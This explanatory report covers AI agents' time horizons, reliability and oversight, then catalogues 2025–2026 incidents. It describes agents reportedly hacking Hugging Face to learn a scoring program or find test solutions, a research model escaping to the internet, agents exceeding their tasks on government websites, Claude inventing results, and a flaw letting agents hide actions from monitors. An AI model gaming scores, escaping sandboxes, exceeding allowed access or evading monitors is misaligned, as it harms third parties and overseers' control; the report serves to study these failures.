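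Differences between tasks also raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. If an agent is ten times as likely to make a fatal mistake at each moment on half the tasks as on the other half, its 50% horizon is 4.1 times its 80% horizon. If it is a hundred times as likely, the ratio is 6.8. So the table above fairly describes jobs where the agent already has every skill it needs, and in those jobs a small gain in reliability can look like sudden agency. When the agent fails a task on every attempt, it lacks something that more careful execution won't supply. The overhang argument holds only if one or two missing components explain most of the failures. METR's results show that failures cluster in particular tasks, but they don't show whether those failures have a common cause.

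The choice of success rate matters for anyone deciding what to let an agent do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability, and that nobody has the data for 95% or 99%. Extending GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish such figures because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could completely change the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. Even if it does, a bank that wants an agent to make payments also needs to know the horizon itself.

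### Work that a program can't mark

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes them too unlike real jobs to support the conclusions people draw from them. The agent doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, it seldom has to use a limited resource sparingly, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin also thinks METR's sample of people is small and biased towards its own acquaintances. METR acknowledges that the tasks are unrealistic, and it found in follow-up work that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked the output.

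Time horizons also vary widely by subject matter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent could therefore have a horizon of days in programming but minutes in some office job.

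The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains the difference, because a program can score a bug fix in seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was good may take a year.

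Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's general index of AI ability. The tasks all came from one organisation, which also judged the results. Still, Epoch knows what it wanted from each task, whereas the makers of public benchmarks often don't.

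METR has also compared agents with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human team would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. Six models each had up to $10,000 per run to improve a highly optimised entry, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. METR says the estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since.

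OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra look better, though OpenAI chose which to publicise. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, on a measure that gives partial credit. On a test of spreadsheets and reports, which is more informative about reliability, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore lie between 62.5% and 91%, depending on how much the questions differ in difficulty. The 62.5% figure is the relevant one for a firm that would have to find the wrong answers itself.

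### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

Benchmarks don't show how well agents do on work that somebody actually wanted done. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports such figures for the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, their agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

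For the September edition, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that investigates records of the work, to judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. It also estimated how long a person would have taken, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention. By November it had revised the method and was reporting tasks that agents completed on their own, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

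The rates also vary with the kind of work:

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

The middle figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which gives the period as August to October.

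According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and model-running tasks, the rates above would produce an average of 52%. If they moved to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to about 66% with the same agents. But people also tend to give harder work to agents they trust more. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year, so the true improvement might be larger than the figures suggest.

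*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, uses these data to argue that METR's graph badly misleads people about real work. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from general ability scores to METR's scale gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Naam acknowledges that METR had expected a gap of up to ten times because its human testers were new to each task, but he thinks the real gap is much bigger and growing.

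The 80% standard accounts for part of his pessimism. METR's curve can be fitted roughly to OpenAI's figures by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. OpenAI's 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to test whether the curve fits, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. But if the pattern is real, OpenAI's agents can sometimes complete much longer jobs than before, while the length of job a researcher can hand over without checking has hardly increased.

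Researchers evidently find agents useful at these success rates. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. A 46% success rate can be worth paying for when a failure costs a few dollars and the researcher can see it quickly, but it would be much less attractive for sending invoices.

### Forecasts and how they turned out

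Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Agents did start doing paid work in 2025, particularly in programming, but Altman was too optimistic about their independence, because they would still need close supervision. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of that year, had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about half an hour, and a lower rate on longer ones.

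*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, accurately predicted that agents that year would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Its numerical forecasts were too high. Commenters on tdo's post noted that it forecast a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. The best score at publication was about 64%, so roughly half of the forecast gain had happened.

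Another commenter questioned the scenario's fastest curve, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that by the end of the year. No model did, but Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months late.

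By late 2026, people were judging the scenario's accuracy by different standards. Its original version predicted that agents would be completing tasks several months long by this point. Naam calls that more than a hundred times too long for real work, and the forecasters have since updated their projections. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers events several months ahead of the scenario, because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Both judgements could be correct, since agents can help researchers work faster even if they fail more than half of their long tasks. But Anthropic had METR redact some of the key findings, and Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains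 much of the acceleration.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced on 6 September that it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is compatible with this definition, which doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. OpenAI set the goal, took the measurements and declared the result itself. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would be much easier to judge if OpenAI published the required success rate in advance.

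*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026 subtitled *Now 10x/Year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because companies can increase a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared on checkable tasks, though the forecast period runs to the end of 2027.

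Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that agents would need about a decade before they could work like an employee. It is too early to judge that forecast. A time horizon of a working week after one year would be evidence against it if METR's tasks were enough like a job, but Epoch's trial suggests that they aren't. Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that agents were developing more slowly than he had expected. He runs a company that sells agents and gains nothing obvious from saying this, so the remark is better evidence of his real expectations than a launch-day prediction would be.

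### Steady growth, jumps and the decision to release

On a logarithmic scale, METR's time horizons have risen in roughly a straight line, with a steeper slope since about 2024. This is steady growth in one sense, but *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains why it can't settle whether capability itself is growing steadily. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so a small rise in score could reflect a very large gain in what the model can do. The paper points out that for a task such as making a scientific discovery, going from no successes to a few would matter far more than any later improvement in the success rate.

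The public data also depend on what companies publish, because METR posts a horizon only once a model is public. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could see one large step at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks the same period looks like a general acceleration when Anthropic's internal models are included. A jump on a public graph may therefore be several smaller steps inside a company.

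A developer can also release abruptly even when capability grows steadily. If horizons doubled every four months and a company released only one model every two years, each model's horizon would be 64 times as long as the previous one's. And a developer that unexpectedly found itself with a much stronger agent could still release it gradually, starting with read-only access to a few customers' files.

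Smooth progress helps staged release only if developers have time to study each system, and at the present pace they have little. METR needs at least one or two weeks to estimate a model's horizon, and when it last listed its missing estimates, it had published no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that spent three months learning from one agent's public use would have a model with nearly twice the horizon by the end.

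## What agents did in use and in testing

Developers learn from public use of an agent only if people give it enough freedom to fail and somebody records what happens. Field studies suggest that people give agents more freedom over time, often by checking on them less rather than by deciding to permit more. But most of the serious failures that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during training and testing, which didn't involve customers.

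### How people loosen their control

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers do. Users may come to trust the agent with experience, but the two groups may also contain different kinds of people. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start.

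Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff appear to have given the agent more freedom as it performed better, although the models also improved during those months, and Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

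Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and about 8,000 (0.8%) looked irreversible. Claude also made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it tended to label actions as involving a person when no one was involved.

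People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably because approving every step of a long job is tedious. The agent's own questions may make up for some of the reduced supervision. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it asked at the right moments.

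Organisations that build agents for their own work allow them much less freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results are based on 86 systems in production or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of these systems ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, so Anthropic would call many of these systems workflows rather than agents. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

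The interviewed teams often gave an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were available to catch them. Some agents could only read data. One wrote bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. This resembles staged release, except that the customer did the staging instead of the AI company. The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the usual limits on agents may well be looser now.

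Programmers can test an agent's work within seconds, but Pan and colleagues describe an AI agent for insurance whose mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. The habits of Claude Code users are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or an insurer would loosen its control over agents.

Perplexity, an AI search company, widened access to its browser agent in steps. It launched the Comet browser on 9 July 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list. It opened the browser to $20 subscribers in August, students in September and everyone else on 2 October. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of Comet queries up to 22 October and classified the agent requests of 100,000 randomly chosen users.

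People who had access from the first day made nine times as many agent requests, on average, as those who joined at general release, but they also had the agent for 105 days instead of 20. If the figure counts total requests, they made less than twice as many per day. Over time, requests shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers, so people may have tried the agent on something trivial before trusting it with work. But the topic of a request is weak evidence of how much freedom the agent had, and editing a document can be less risky than booking a flight.

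Most of the people who wrote the Comet study worked for Perplexity, which began replacing the agent with a better one the day after the sample ended. By the time the study appeared in December, the agent whose use it described in detail was out of date.

Smaller studies suggest that people want to give agents more freedom gradually but may find it hard to judge how much to give. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of agents for household energy choices, every participant initially wanted an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission. Some imagined allowing more as it earned their trust. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), Shome, Krishnan and Das asked 31 people to try Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match their expectations. Someone who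 misjudges an agent's abilities will probably also misjudge how closely to watch it.

These studies describe only part of the world's use of agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that earlier research focuses on US-based platforms and contains little about Chinese ones. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) compares how individuals, organisations and OpenAI staff use Codex. It treats OpenAI as a preview of heavy use because staff there have no limits on their AI use, but warns that OpenAI isn't typical of organisations today.

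### More code and less human review

Software companies have given agents more work than most other companies have, and their records show what happened to human checking as output grew. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which colleagues can inspect before accepting it.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed software company asked its engineers to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

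That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while the coworkers go from 20 to 22. The adopter's output would have risen 10% anyway, so AI is estimated to have multiplied it by 1.5 / 1.1 ≈ 1.36.

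Their main estimate from this kind of comparison is a 46% increase. Two alternative methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and the company paid for as much of it as they wanted. An ordinary firm might gain less.

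The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end. The company had set a target for output but none for supervision. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet.

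The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software. The typical review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from people with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI.

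AI coding tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may use it privately. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases.

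Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), a stage's output is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

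A is the work coming from AI and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. A company that wants more than that has to hire people or let AI take over more of the checking as well, which is the pressure Gwern described. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly let AI do more of the checking.

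Even without human checks, agents might not produce much that people want. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were publishing more new apps, but total use of new apps during their first three months had not increased on any of the four app marketplaces studied.

### Where the main failures happened

An incident belongs to the stage at which the agent was working when it occurred, even if customers could already use the same model. By that rule, the main cases fall into these groups:

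| Date | Stage | What happened | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Released product | A spying group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations | A few intrusions succeeded |
| April to July 2026 | Evaluation | Anthropic's models breached three real organisations | A harmful software package ran on 15 systems |
| June 2026 | Probably testing | OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites | California cites the case in its lawsuit |
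| July 2026 | Evaluation | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data | The agents accessed five customer datasets |
| Summer 2026 | Not established | OpenAI's agents exceeded their tasks on US government websites | The agents gathered open data and republished some of it |
| 20 September 2026 | Training | An OpenAI research model reached the internet | OpenAI paused training for a second time |

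In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, which made the attackers' work harder. Because Claude largely did what its users wanted, the case is mainly evidence about misuse of a public product, not about an agent escaping control.

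The Hugging Face breach began in a test of whether OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its investigators believe the agents were looking for the test's solutions instead of solving the exercises. METR investigated in August and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. In both accounts, the agents went far outside the test to pursue something connected with their score. The five datasets they accessed seemed to relate to such tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data.

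OpenAI said the breach mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6, which selected customers already had, was also involved. A released model therefore contributed to a failure in testing. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

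Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's evaluations went wrong because the company had configured them badly. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the earliest breach happened in April. NPR reports that Meta has also found its systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had broadly similar failures, so the problem probably isn't specific to OpenAI's engineering.

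The case involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to classify as use or testing. It is probably the one in California's complaint about access to Australian government data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes a complaint about development, training and testing, which suggests that the agents weren't part of a product. But the complaint also covers OpenAI's internal infrastructure, and neither the model nor the task is public. Testing is the most likely stage, but the case isn't an established example of it.

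The Insider, a Russian news site citing NBC News, reports that agents found developers' access keys on the US Department of Education's website but collected only open data. Other agents republished public records from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being asked. The harm was small, but in both cases agents went beyond their instructions during ordinary research rather than a hacking exercise.

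### The pauses and the lawsuit

Help Net Security reports that, besides halting some reinforcement learning for two weeks, OpenAI initially stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It assessed individual jobs before letting them restart. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

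Under the August rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. The 20 September incident was an early test of these rules. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers intervened.

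If the allegation is correct, OpenAI had improved more at detecting escapes than at stopping them. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Detecting the September escape in minutes was a big improvement, but an alert gives little protection if the agent can keep working while people discuss the alert.

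Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, which OpenAI counts as 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says none of the routes they found was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, and that it repaired the weaknesses before training resumed.

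One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many web programs use, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

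California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the company misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants a court order making OpenAI improve its safeguards, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might instead count something else, such as misleading statements. Even so, an order limiting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

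### What developers changed after real use

Developers made some changes after public use. OpenAI, for example, withdrew ChatGPT's browsing plugin in 2023. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and improved its systems for detecting similar misuse. Anthropic would have struggled to learn how spies would organise a campaign around Claude Code without giving outsiders access to it, but it learned this only after real intrusions had harmed the victims.

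Customer use can also improve the tests. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed began with a small set of questions and correct answers, then collected users' interactions and added new cases after expert review. Public use also let Anthropic measure how people's approval habits change, which it couldn't have done in a test without ordinary users.

Skilled testers can provide some of the same benefit without a public release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. The flaws, combined with an attack on the agent, could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had signed in. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access and later tested the released product, but OpenAI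 could have given it a finished version to test before selling that version to anyone.

Pan and colleagues also found that when some teams switched to a newer model, their existing instructions and tests no longer worked as intended, so they kept the old model running alongside it. What a team learns about how one model behaves may therefore not apply to the next. Limits on an agent's permissions and network access should stay useful for longer because they depend less on the model's behavior, though a more capable agent may still find a way around them.

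### What gradual release could have prevented

Gradual public release could hardly have exposed the danger that led to the Hugging Face breach. The breach occurred during an OpenAI test in which METR counted about 1,200 agents. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the main model had reduced safeguards. No customer could use OpenAI's models in that way. Some customers had been using GPT-5.6 for weeks, but OpenAI still ran the test in an environment the agents could escape.

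A supporter of staged release could point out that the breach involved intermediate models, did limited damage, and led OpenAI to find many other weaknesses. This is an advantage of building models in steps, but a company gets it by training and testing intermediate models, whether or not it sells them. Selling them can add to the risk if each launch requires more training runs and dangerous evaluations on a deadline.

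Smaller steps inside OpenAI would have been more likely to help than a slower product launch. The company could have run ten agents before it ran 1,200, and left the normal safeguards on until the test environment had withstood a serious escape attempt. It could also have required its monitors to stop a run automatically. These measures might have failed against a sufficiently capable model, but they address what went wrong in July and September much more directly.

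A developer that waited for a finished general model would need the same precautions, because it would still have to train and test its agents. Its failures might also be less visible, because no outside victim would report a failure confined to the company's own computers. The public learned of the July breach from a victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

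The number of known incidents can't show which stage is most dangerous. After July, OpenAI searched its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, so the 2026 list is long partly because OpenAI looked harder. Nobody has published a comparable search of what customers' agents did. Calculating an incident rate would also require the number of actions at each stage, which OpenAI hasn't released.

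Companies decide much of what the public learns about how their agents behave. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time California sued, but had told the state's investigators about more than 80. OpenAI identified these cases itself, and not all of them were successful attacks.

Companies leave similar gaps in what they publish about the agents they sell. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had safety evaluations specific to the agent rather than the underlying model. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. They ran no experiments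 on the agents, so the index doesn't record how the agents behave. It also leaves out systems that companies use only internally, so it has no entry for a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.
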